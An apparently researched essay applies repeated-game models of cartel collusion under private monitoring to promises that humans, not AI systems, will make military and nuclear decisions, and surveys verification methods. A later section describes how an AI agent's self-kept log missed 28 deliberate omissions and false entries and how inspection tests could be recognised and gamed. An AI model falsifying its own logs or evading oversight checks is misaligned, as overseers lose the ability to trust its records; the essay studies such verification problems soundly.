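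In the running example, a one-round price war is enough to deter secret price cuts when the firms send messages. The war costs each firm about 0.98, or 0.93 in present value because it comes one round later. A secret cut raises the chance of a war by 38 percentage points, so it costs the firm that makes it an expected 0.38 × 0.93 = 0.35, more than the 0.25 it gains. The firms' average payoff is about 0.98 per round.

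A firm that has cheated would like to avoid the price war by announcing whatever its rival is about to announce, but its own sales are now a poor guide to the rival's. Its best option is to report its sales truthfully, which matches the rival's report 60% of the time. Always giving the same report matches 50% of the time. A firm that has kept to the agreed price matches 98% of the time by telling the truth, so it has a strong reason to be honest.

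The same scheme would fail with the independent signals of the earlier sections. If signals have accuracy 0.9, a firm that cheats knows that its rival has probably seen a bad signal, and could match it by announcing a bad signal too. The firms also have to make their announcements at the same time, because a firm that spoke second could copy the first. According to Aoyagi (2005), players reported simultaneously in the earliest models of communication under private monitoring.

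### Why the firms cannot do as well in silence

In Awaya and Krishna's model, a firm's sales carry a little information about its rival's price. To show that messages are necessary, Awaya and Krishna therefore had to prove that firms cannot collude well using that information alone.

In the running example, suppose that a player's action changes the distribution of the other player's signals by at most 0.001 in any round.

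1. Consider a player who abandons its strategy and always defects. It gains 0.25 in every round in which it would have cooperated.
2. The other player reacts only to its own signals, so after t rounds its chance of cooperating can have fallen by at most 0.001t. With δ = 0.95, the discounted average of this fall is at most 19 × 0.001 = 0.019.
3. The other's cooperation is worth 1.25 to a defector, so the reaction costs at most 1.25 × 0.019, or about 0.024 per round.
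4. If the player had meant to cooperate in more than about 9.5% of rounds, always defecting would pay. No equilibrium without messages can therefore have more cooperation than that.

In their 2019 paper, Awaya and Krishna prove a limit of this kind for any finite game with any number of players. They express it through the coarse correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan of action at random, and each player must decide whether to accept it before learning their own part. Any payoffs that players can reach in the repeated game without messages can also be reached through a one-shot plan that no player could gain more than a small amount by refusing. That amount depends on the players' patience and shrinks as the signals become noisier.

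Messages are valuable when the players' signals are noisy and are strongly correlated when the players act efficiently but less so when somebody deviates. For any high but fixed discount factor, some signals of this kind allow an equilibrium with messages that is better than every equilibrium without them. The players combine their reports into a score, and a low score makes punishment more likely.

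The second condition seems natural outside markets too. Two experts who study a question carefully tend to reach similar answers, and their answers differ more if one of them shirks. Messages may not help if a deviation makes the signals more alike. Under perfect or public monitoring, messages also add nothing to equilibrium payoffs, provided the players can already coordinate on a shared random event.

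This method still works when rounds are shorter, although shorter rounds can destroy cooperation when players rely on a noisy price. Awaya (2021), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an example with g = l = 1 and an interest rate of 5%, in which alarms reach each player at random moments. Each player receives alarms at the same rate whatever the players do, but alarms that reach only one of them are ten times as frequent when one player defects. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium without messages, but players who can send messages can compare their alarms, and their best payoff then approaches a limit of at least 0.889 as the rounds become shorter.

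### Giving players a positive reason to be honest

Honest reporting in the 1998 constructions depends on players being indifferent between lying and telling the truth, because a player's report cannot affect its own payoff. Critics found the same weakness in belief-free equilibria.

In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024) study a stricter kind of equilibrium. After any sequence of public messages, a player who deviates by taking the wrong action or sending the wrong message must lose at least some fixed amount, unless the deviation changes nothing. The paper gives conditions under which patient players can still sustain the full range of payoffs in such equilibria.

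The price-matching example meets their requirement. A firm that secretly cuts its price loses about 0.10 in present value, net of its gain. A firm that keeps to the agreed price but misreports its sales loses about 0.90. During a price war, a firm that raises its price loses 0.25, and the announcements have no effect. Because each of these losses is well above zero, small errors about payoffs or patience do not change what the firms should do.

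Punishments are restricted because every player, including the one being punished, must strictly prefer to play its part. In some games, the other players therefore cannot hold a player down to the worst payoff they could otherwise force on it. This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against a defector is strictly better than cooperating.

The incentives in the example are strict only because the players' signals are correlated. With independent signals, neither player can use its own signal to check whether the other's report is honest. Communication therefore resolves the concern about indifference in markets like Awaya and Krishna's, but not in every relationship with private signals.

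### What cartels told each other

American sugar refiners met every week from the late 1920s under the cover of a trade association, the Sugar Institute. In 2001, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes of these meetings. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) report in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* that the refiners used the meetings to interpret and adapt their agreement, plan jointly profitable moves and decide whether anyone had cheated. Genesove and Mullin also found that refiners explained moves that others might have mistaken for cheating. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. Such discussion conveys much more than an exchange of the words "high" and "low", and it allowed the refiners to respond proportionately.

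Later cartels exchanged sales figures more systematically. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, draws details from decisions of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Citric acid producers sent their tonnage for each region to a secretariat by the seventh of every month, and the secretariat telephoned back the figures for each firm. Vitamin producers exchanged figures weekly. Both cartels expected a firm that was selling too much to slow down. In the zinc phosphate cartel, members assigned customers to a firm that had fallen short of its quota, to compensate it.

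Members often could not verify these figures for about a year, until they learned more from audits, annual reports or trade statistics. A firm could in principle have cut its price and understated its sales throughout that year, so it is puzzling that members bothered to exchange reports.

Spector argues that a lie is easier to prove than a price cut. Once reliable figures arrive, the other firms can be certain that a report was false, whereas an unexpected gain in sales may be due to luck. They can therefore deter lies by threatening a price war, and because nobody lies, they never have to start one. Honest reports reveal a shift in market shares early, so the firms can correct it by reallocating sales instead of starting a price war.

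In Spector's model, which has at least three firms, reports of this kind can let firms charge near-monopoly prices in every round when no symmetric equilibrium without randomization or messages would. He assumes a rather special pattern of demand to get this result. In Awaya and Krishna's model, firms' sales figures stay private forever, so Spector's model is closer to these cartels in that respect.

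Real audits were not fully reliable either. The Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited the sales figures of the lysine cartel, whose members made an additive for animal feed. The Japanese producer Ajinomoto nevertheless hid some of its sales from the auditors.

### Payments between members

In *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz modelled a cartel in which neither prices nor sales become public. A firm that reports sales above its quota pays the firms that sold less. Like the fines described earlier, these payments take away the gain from stealing customers without destroying any of the cartel's profit.

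The payments also tempt a firm to underreport its sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the firms counter this by making a breakdown of the cartel more likely when total reported sales are low. A firm that hides sales saves money now but risks its future profits. The model fits several features of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels, some of which disguised compensation as ordinary sales between members.

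Cartel members did not always compensate each other immediately. According to Spector, members of the citric acid cartel monitored sales during the year partly to avoid large payments at the end of it. They do not seem to have treated a firm as cheating if it failed to slow its sales immediately. Waiting makes sense if good and bad months tend to cancel out, for the same reason that players using a review strategy count signals over many rounds.

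Talk can also help firms that see each other's prices perfectly. Robert Clark and Jean-François Houde studied petrol stations in Quebec whose owners agreed on price rises by telephone. The owners could see cheating on the signs outside each station, but they still had to settle who would raise prices first. Some stations raised theirs later than others, and the customers they gained in the meantime worked like a payment. When a criminal investigation became public in 2008 and the calls stopped, retail margins fell. Comparing margins before and after the calls stopped gives better evidence that talk matters than the records of a cartel that talked throughout, though the investigation may also have frightened the owners into competing.

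### Messages in the laboratory

Evidence from prosecuted cartels also leaves out cartels that avoided detection, and researchers often cannot see the signals the firms received. Dvorak and Fehrler therefore ran an experiment in which subjects played a prisoner's dilemma. The nine treatments combined perfect, public or private monitoring with no communication, chat before the first round only, or chat before every round.

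Chat raised cooperation under all three kinds of monitoring. Subjects who could talk only before the first round cooperated at a high rate at the start, but when signals were noisy, their cooperation then declined much faster than that of subjects who could keep talking. With repeated chat, cooperation stayed high even when signals were private. Under perfect monitoring, repeated chat added much less beyond the benefit of the first conversation.

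Many subjects with private signals truthfully told their partners what they had seen. Those who could chat were also more willing to overlook a bad signal and to resume cooperation after a punishment. This fits the idea that people use messages to clear up false alarms, but it does not directly test Awaya and Krishna's mechanism, because the signals were independent and a subject who cheated could predict fairly well what their partner had seen. Free conversation may also have worked in other ways, for example by building trust.

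Other experiments suggest that what people are free to say matters. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), subjects colluded most successfully when they had made credible threats, before play began, to punish cheating. Promises to collude helped too. When subjects could only choose from a fixed set of messages, they made no credible threats, although the set included threats of punishment. People may need to explain a plan before others believe it, whereas standard theory would treat a threat as cheap talk however a player expressed it. The game had no noise, so threats helped players agree on a plan rather than detect cheating.

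Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared free-form written messages with price announcements alone. When the firms differed, announcements raised prices, but subjects showed little sign of coordinating. With free-form messages, they coordinated on high prices in every market the experimenters tried. The extra benefit of these messages was larger when there were more firms or when the firms differed.

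### When firms do better knowing less

Some cartels have deliberately hidden their members' individual figures from one another. Members of a graphite producers' cartel passed a calculator around the table, and each secretly added its own sales. Each member could see the total and work out its own market share, but not anyone else's. Makers of copper plumbing tubes first exchanged individual figures, then switched to a statistics bureau that reported only totals.

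Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky argue in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) that a firm can use information about its rivals to detect cheating, but also to work out when and where cheating would be most profitable.

Suppose two firms agree to stay in their own home markets. Demand in each market is either one unit or three, with equal probability in every round, and each unit earns a profit of 1. A firm can take nearly all the profit in the other's market for one round by charging slightly less there. The home firm notices at once, collusion ends, and neither firm earns anything afterwards. With δ = 0.55, the future profits that a cheating firm gives up are worth 2 × 0.55/0.45 = 2.44.

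If a firm cannot see the demand in its rival's market, it expects to gain 2 from a raid and has no reason to try one. If it can see the demand, it waits until three units are for sale and gains 3, which is more than it loses. The firms can therefore collude at this discount factor only if they keep their demand secret. Sharing past sales figures would also make collusion harder if strong demand tended to last more than one round, because a rival could use them to decide when to raid.

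Privacy helps here because each firm can already detect a raid from its own sales, so more information would mainly help a firm that wants to cheat. Cartels that divide up markets or customers may often be in this position. In Awaya and Krishna's market, by contrast, neither firm can detect a price cut from its own sales, so the firms need to compare figures. Privacy does not always help, however. In 2017, Sugaya and Wolitzky had also found conditions under which players with private signals can never do better than they would under perfect monitoring.

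Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, show that firms may be able to collude almost perfectly while keeping their individual sales private, if they learn the industry's total sales. Each firm's own sales may vary widely, but total sales usually vary much less. If a price cut brings new buyers into the market, the total rises by more than chance would normally explain. The firms don't know who cut the price, so they have to punish everybody, but false alarms are rare enough that this reduces their profits only slightly.

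This result challenges a common rule in antitrust law. Authorities in Europe, the United States and Japan restrict exchanges of individual firms' data but usually allow exchanges of totals, reasoning that firms cannot punish a cheat they cannot identify. But how much a total reveals depends on the market. In Stigler's example, the number of buyers is fixed and a secret price cut only moves customers from one seller to another, so total sales would stay the same.

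## Promises to keep humans in control, modelled as a repeated game

A human-control commitment is a promise by a state or firm that humans, not AI systems, will make a specified class of decisions. Rivals who exchange such promises are in much the same position as the firms in Stigler's cartel, because each may gain by secretly breaking its promise and has only indirect evidence of whether the others have broken theirs.

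### What states have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing archived by The American Presidency Project, a US official called it the first such statement by the United States and China. The newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The statement does not define human control or commit either side to any particular action, and the readout mentions no way of checking compliance.

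Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have produced more text but no binding promise. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a future instrument. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that these elements require human judgment and control and specify how people should exercise both.

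The experts weakened the text before they adopted it. An August draft had required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) welcomed. The final version dropped all four terms and the references to design and development after Russia and the United States insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

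In November 2026, the treaty's parties had to decide what to do with these elements. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. So the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

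AI firms could make similar promises to each other, for example that a person will approve every change to how a model is trained. Rivals would see the resulting products but not whether a person had approved the changes.

### What would count as defection

The model needs a clear line between cooperating and defecting. The draft that the experts took into their last session came fairly close to drawing one for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its main components of human control:

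- a responsible chain of command oversees the weapon
- its operations have limits, for example on area, duration, types of target and number of engagements
- only a human can change its targets or mission
- someone can deactivate or neutralize it.

On this definition, a state would defect by using a weapon that lacked any one of these. A rival can observe where a weapon operates and for how long, but it is much harder to tell whether the software could have changed the target without human approval, because a strike looks the same from outside either way.

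States also disagree about who should decide what counts as adequate human control. Russia told the UN meeting that states themselves should decide on the forms and methods of control. If they did, a rival could know how a weapon works and still have no agreed basis for calling it a violation. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, so the same weapon might comply in one setting and not in another. It would also have let states keep a minimum number of otherwise forbidden weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. A rival that discovered such a weapon would not know whether it belonged to the permitted stock.

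The nuclear statement leaves even more questions open. States hardly ever face a decision to use nuclear weapons, so rivals have no regular conduct to observe and must judge from preparations, such as changes to warning and command systems. The statement also does not settle whether a human is in control if an officer has one minute to approve an attack that an AI system recommends.

### What a state gains by delegating

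A government may gain nothing by secretly handing decisions to AI systems. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither the United States nor China had seemed about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. If each government prefers to keep humans in control whatever the other does, the promise needs no enforcement, but it also changes little.

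The kind of game depends on how a state would respond if it could be sure of what its rival was doing.

| Best choice if the rival keeps humans in control | Best choice if the rival delegates | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control | Keep humans in control | No dilemma |
| Keep humans in control | Delegate | Stag hunt |
| Delegate | Keep humans in control | Hawk-dove |
| Delegate | Delegate | Prisoner's dilemma, if both prefer mutual human control to mutual delegation |

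In a stag hunt, each side prefers to keep its promise unless it expects the other to delegate. Robert Jervis analysed arms competition between states partly in these terms in 1978, as Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Noisy signals can undo cooperation here too. Suppose a state's payoff is 1 if both sides keep humans in control, 0.75 if it delegates while its rival complies, 0 if both delegate, and −1 if it alone keeps humans in control. It should then delegate if it thinks the chance that its rival is complying is below 80%. If it starts out 95% sure of compliance and receives a signal of cheating that is 90% accurate, its estimate falls to 68%, and it delegates out of caution.

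In a hawk-dove game, a state gains by delegating if its rival keeps humans in control. But mutual delegation is so dangerous that if its rival delegates, the state would rather keep humans in control. A threat to delegate in response is therefore hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it.

The prisoner's dilemma fits best where speed decides who wins, so a state that waits for human approval would lose to one that does not. Dasdan argues that AI development in general is a prisoner's dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold, and cites the war between Russia and Ukraine as an example of the competitive pressure, since both sides rapidly expanded drone production and use despite international talks on weapons. But countries at war may care far more about the present round than about later ones, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what rivals at peace would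 do.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the danger of mutual delegation can make a promise easier to keep. Suppose each side gets 1 if both keep humans in control and 0 if both delegate, while a side that delegates against a compliant rival gets 2. Then g, the ratio of the gain from defecting to the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, is 1. If the risk of an accidental war lowers the payoff from mutual delegation to −1, that difference doubles and g falls to 0.5.

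### What each side can see

No government publishes how often it would detect a broken promise, so the table gives a rough judgement of how three kinds of evidence fit the model.

| Evidence | Why it can mislead | Does the other side know what the observer saw? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | Sources may be wrong or out of date | Usually not |
| Reaction speeds in exercises or clashes | Better training can look like automation | Partly, since it knows its own speed but not what the observer recorded |
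| Incidents, such as an attack on the wrong target | People also make such mistakes | Often, if the incident becomes public |

Intelligence reports come closest to private signals, so a state that expects its rival to comply has little reason to punish the rival over a report that suggests cheating. The two states could compare what they have seen, as the cartels did, but a government that shares its intelligence may also reveal how it got it.

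Public incidents let both sides respond at the same time. Even so, a state may not know whether its own forces broke the promise, for example if a commander in the field switched off an approval step. The dropped traceability requirement might have helped the state find out, but it would have given a rival no information unless the state shared its records.

In a crisis, both sides can also misread each other at once. If both put their forces on alert, both will react faster, and each may suspect that the other has automated its decisions. Such correlated errors can make punishment credible, but here they could lead both states to automate their decisions during a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous.

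A round of the game is the time between a party's opportunities to reassess its rival and change its own conduct. These might be yearly intelligence reviews for states or model releases for firms. Patience, δ, depends on the length of the round as well as on the parties. If the arrangement has a 10% chance of ending each year, δ is 0.9 for yearly reviews but only 0.66 for reviews every four years. But as in the earlier examples, more frequent reviews do not necessarily help.

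### An illustrative example

Formal work on AI governance has not yet addressed noisy signals. Dasdan derives an exact condition under which a trigger arrangement sustains full cooperation in a repeated dilemma, and verifies the proof by computer, but leaves the problem of false alarms open. Dasdan also offers only a hypothesis, not a result, about whether cooperation in AI development can last.

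We can get a rough idea of what false alarms might do by applying the earlier results to two states that have promised to keep humans in control. The values here, g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9, are invented for illustration. A state that delegates while its rival complies gets 2 instead of 1, the rival gets −1, and the arrangement lasts 10 rounds on average. If each state could see the other's conduct perfectly, grim trigger would require a discount factor of only 0.5, so the states are patient enough to keep the promise in that case.

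Now let each state receive independent private signals. Generous tit-for-tat requires the gap between a state's cooperation rates after good and bad signals to be

1 / [0.9 × 2 × (2p − 1)] = 0.556 / (2p − 1).

The gap cannot exceed 1, so the accuracy p must be at least about 0.78. At an accuracy of 0.9, the gap is 0.69, so a state should begin to delegate after more than two thirds of its bad signals.

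Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound limits what any strategy can achieve. A state's payoff lies between −1 and 2, so its variance is at most 3²/4 = 2.25. At an accuracy of 0.52, detectability is 0.0064, and a state that cooperates in a share q of rounds must satisfy

q ≤ √(9 × 0.0064q × 2.25).

It can therefore cooperate in at most 13% of rounds. At an accuracy of 0.55, the same calculation gives a limit of 82%. The limits are tighter if we account for payoffs varying less when both states mostly defect, as in the earlier example.

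| Accuracy of signals | Limit using the largest possible variance | Tighter limit | Average cooperation under generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 13% | 0% | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.55 | 82% | 63% | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.6 | None | 88% | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.7 | None | 97% | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.8 | None | 99% | 63% |
| 0.9 | None | Nearly 100% | 86% |

If signals are barely more accurate than a coin toss, no strategy can sustain the promise. At accuracies between about 0.54 and 0.78, the bound does not rule out cooperation, but neither generous tit-for-tat nor the two-state strategy can sustain it. Review strategies would again take too long. Whether some other strategy would work is an open question.

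The accuracy required depends heavily on g, the gain from delegating. With δ still at 0.9 and l equal to g, generous tit-for-tat needs an accuracy of 0.61 if g is 0.25 and 0.92 if g is 3. If g is 9, it needs perfect signals. The same intelligence service could therefore be accurate enough to support a promise about nuclear launch decisions, where delegating may gain little, but not one about battlefield weapons.

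The type of evidence also matters. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume full support, so no signal ever proves a violation. Suppose instead that each round of delegation has some chance of producing public, conclusive proof, such as a leaked order, and that compliance never produces such proof. The states can then cooperate fully by punishing only proven violations. Delegating for one round gains 1 and risks the loss of all future cooperation, which is worth 9, so a one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough to deter it. Rare proof can therefore support more cooperation than regular signals that are right 70% of the time. But the proof must be public, because a state that alone held it might prefer to conceal it to preserve the relationship.

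### Where the model fits badly

The example assumes that the same two players face the same choice in every round and can always change course. Real promises to keep humans in control differ in several ways, most of which make cooperation harder.

The most serious objection is that a state might expect delegation to bring a decisive advantage that would leave its rival unable to punish it. Suppose a surprise defection in the example has some chance of letting the defector earn 2 in every later round. If it fails, both sides delegate from then on and earn 0. Once the chance of success exceeds 44%, defecting is the better choice even under perfect monitoring, so better intelligence would not help. Generous tit-for-tat fails much sooner because it only just offsets the ordinary gain from defecting. Unless the states responded more strongly to bad signals, any chance of a decisive advantage would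 make defecting the better choice. The objection is weaker for promises about narrow classes of decisions, since delegating those is unlikely to decide the whole rivalry.

AI systems that are now too unreliable to trust with a decision may outperform people at it in later rounds, which would raise g. If both sides knew when delegating would become irresistible, cooperation would unravel as it does in a game with a known last round. Cooperation is easier to sustain if the date is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance in each round that the gain becomes too large to resist, the effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the accuracy that generous tit-for-tat needs rises from 0.78 to 0.81. Technical progress could also help cooperation if it improved detection more than concealment.

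Delegation may be hard to reverse by the next round, because a military that automates a task may dismiss or stop training the people who used to do it. This is a problem for generous tit-for-tat, which relies on short punishments. At an accuracy of 0.9, a compliant state in the example would still face retaliation in about 7% of rounds. If each retaliation were permanent, the chance that both states still had humans in control after 10 rounds would be only 24%.

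Persistence also has an advantage, because a lasting violation gives the other side more chances to notice it. If five independent yearly signals each have an accuracy of 0.6, the majority is correct 68% of the time. If automation takes years of visible preparation, a rival may also be able to respond before the defector gains anything. But persistence makes mistaken punishments more harmful, and whether this outweighs the easier detection depends on how common false alarms are.

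Signals can be noisy, and states can also manipulate them. In the example, generous tit-for-tat works only if delegating raises the chance of a bad signal by at least 56 percentage points. If false alarms occur in 10% of rounds, the strategy fails once a state that delegates can get its chance of being noticed below 66%. A compliant state might also want to look as if it had delegated, for instance by exaggerating how fast it would respond to an attack in order to deter one. Both kinds of deception make cooperation harder because they make signals less informative.

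Leaders sometimes leave office soon after making a promise, as Biden did about two months after the statement with Xi. Such turnover generally makes violations harder to deter. If there were a 25% chance each year that a new leader would take over and ignore past promises, the discount factor in the example would fall from 0.9 to about 0.68, and generous tit-for-tat would need an accuracy of 0.87. However, officials and military commanders often stay on and may keep to the arrangement. A change of leader can also help by giving both sides an obvious moment to end a punishment that began with a false alarm.

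The example has only two players, and a multilateral treaty adds further difficulties. Dasdan cites Thomas Schelling's work on models in which the gain from defecting is fixed and each member of a group bears only a small share of the harm. As the group grows, each member has more reason to defect. A state that delegates may also face many rivals with different evidence about it, and they cannot easily punish it without also delegating, which would harm states that kept their promise. The nuclear statement avoids part of this problem by covering only two countries, though either may want to delegate in response to a third country that has promised nothing.

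Dasdan reaches a similarly pessimistic view by comparing AI governance with past efforts to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges AI to be the harder case on most of eight dimensions. Dasdan also scores AI breakthroughs as harder to govern than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index the paper calls heuristic. These are qualitative judgements about AI development as a whole. A promise that covers one class of decisions could be considerably easier to keep, especially if neither side gains much by breaking it.

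## Arrangements that could make such promises enforceable

Two rivals can make a promise easier to enforce by agreeing in advance on what each may inspect and how each will respond to suspicious evidence. Suppose the two states from the earlier example, with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9, have private signals with an accuracy of 0.8. Under generous tit-for-tat, they keep humans in control in 63% of rounds. The table shows this percentage for several other arrangements, assuming they work as intended.

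| Arrangement | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| One private signal per round | 63% |
| Halving the gain from delegating (g = l = 0.5) | 81% |
| Going by the majority of three independent signals | 85% |
| Making a second, independent check before retaliating | 93% |
| Sharing all signals and compensating the other side after a bad one | 100% |

### Shared evidence

If both states see the same evidence, they can punish together, as in Green and Porter's price wars, but sharing evidence has little other benefit by itself. With one shared signal of accuracy 0.8 and a joint punishment, cooperation in the example reaches only 67%, because false alarms are as common as before.

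Compensation removes the rest of the loss. After a bad signal about its conduct, a state would have to give the other something worth at least 1/0.6 = 1.67, which cancels the gain from delegating. It would comply, because refusing would end cooperation worth 9. But honest states would also have to compensate the other in 20% of rounds, and a government might struggle to explain to its citizens why it was compensating a rival for a probable false alarm.

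Joint inspections are the most direct way to share evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts therefore developed a detector that distinguished the two missiles by their neutron emissions, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. The paper also notes that AI systems offer no comparable physical measurement. A state can change its software after the inspectors leave.

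A shared log of decisions would cover the time between inspections. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident by adding to each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show. However, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log cannot show events that nobody recorded. It cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. Fingerprinting exposed none of them when the agent's own software kept the log, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. For a human-control commitment, the other side would therefore need some say over the recording equipment, not just a copy of the records.

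Proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance. If the list of permitted actions is complete, one authenticated record of a forbidden action can be enough to prove a violation. Even if such proof is rare, it can deter cheating when both sides see it.

States could also exchange reports and treat disagreement between them as a warning sign, as in Awaya and Krishna's model of a cartel. After a close encounter between their aircraft, for example, each state could submit its record of who approved what and when, and its measurements of the other's reactions. A state that had automated its response would have to invent an approval time that fitted the other state's measurements without having seen them. The method would be useless for decisions that leave no trace outside the state that makes them. Cartels exchanged sales reports for years, but sales are much easier to define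 than approvals.

A trusted third party can gather evidence that the two sides would not show each other, then give both the same conclusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something similar for nuclear materials. It checks what states declare and refers apparent violations to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. But even a perfect mediator cannot make a promise enforceable if the underlying signals are too weak, because Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound holds even with such a mediator.

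### Checking again before retaliating

In the example, at an accuracy of 0.8, each state has to retaliate after about 93% of its bad signals, because a milder response would make delegating profitable. The states can be lenient after a first bad signal only if they then look for more evidence.

Suppose a state that receives a bad signal orders a second check, with the same accuracy and independent errors, and retaliates only if the second result is also bad. A compliant rival fails both checks with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and a delegating rival with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The difference is 0.6, the same as with one signal, so the threat deters cheating just as well, but false alarms are only a fifth as common. For any accuracy p, the second check leaves the difference unchanged because p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1.

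Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list steps an inspecting body could take after an ambiguous finding. It could ask for clarification, then investigate the site or staff more closely, and then seek more intrusive access. In an emergency, it could demand that the other side switch off its computing clusters during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot build a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. The IAEA already follows up some ambiguous findings by recounting all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. Arms control also uses standing consultative commissions, in which experts from both sides discuss such findings.

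The second check helps only if its errors have a different source from the first check's. Two intelligence reports based on the same mistaken informant count as a single signal. An honest state would also face an investigation in 20% of rounds, and a dishonest one could use the time to hide the evidence.

Longer review periods reduce noise, as they do in review strategies generally, and some cartels settled their accounts only once a year. But a state can cheat for only part of a period. Suppose each period has 15 signals, each with an accuracy of 0.6, and a rival delegates throughout the next period if most of them are bad. The majority is right 79% of the time, which is just enough to deter a state from delegating for the whole period. If the state delegates for only a fifteenth of the period, it gains about 0.067 and loses about 0.057 in expectation, so it still benefits from cheating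 a little. More signals per period would help, but the states would have to wait longer for each review.

### Reducing what a state gains by delegating

Some changes reduce the temptation to break a promise, so monitoring can be less accurate. Automation is most attractive to a nuclear-armed state that plans to strike back within minutes, before incoming missiles destroy its own. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from such plans. If a state can wait hours before responding, the minutes a human takes to decide matter little. But it can wait only if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive the first attack.

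The association also recommends a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control, and talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would slow delegation because someone would have to remove it first. Inspectors could also check for it. Compensation like that used by cartels is less promising here because a battlefield advantage is harder to hand back than a month's sales.

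### What the proposed inspections could detect

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published many proposals for verifying AI agreements, nearly all of them about computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) openly treats large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous development, because people understand too little about the dangers to ban them directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adapts the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material into registries of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are, who has them and what they do. These checks could serve as a trial for later agreements between states.

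*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the task into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two feasible but expect the third to fail as dangerous systems come to need fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but the facilities it identified held only 15% of them. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

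None of the measures in this comparison is designed to show who made a decision. A model that recommends or approves a strike might run on a handful of chips, so two states could account for every large data centre and still not know whether the other had kept its promise. Baker and colleagues analyse only AI workloads that run on thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses.

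Their work is still relevant because it covers any rule expressible as a measurable property of models, data or code. They describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, one intercepts data passing between chips, and one compares declared work with measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The next table gives a rough judgement of how such methods and the logs described earlier would apply to a human-control commitment.

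| Method | What it can establish | Does it show that a human decided? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and satellite images | Where chips are | No |
| Power meters and reruns of declared work | Whether declared computing accounts for the total | No |
| Chip security features and code inspection | Which software ran | Only whether the software required an approval |
| Logs kept outside the system | Which approvals took place, if nothing bypassed the log | Partly, since the person may have approved everything automatically |
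| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff did and saw | Yes, if they know and are willing to tell |

The methods that depend on people come closest to making such promises enforceable. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes suit rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work, and employees might likewise notice the removal of an approval step. These methods need little new technology, whereas the chip-based ones can probably be circumvented until engineers solve several open problems. But how well the human methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so a few officers in a nuclear command centre might keep a secret that a large company could not.

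*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking what researchers do, including automated code reviews and sting operations. Inspectors could test human control in a similar way, by feeding a simulated attack into a command system and checking whether it takes any action before a person approves it. A state that recognized the test could temporarily restore human approval.

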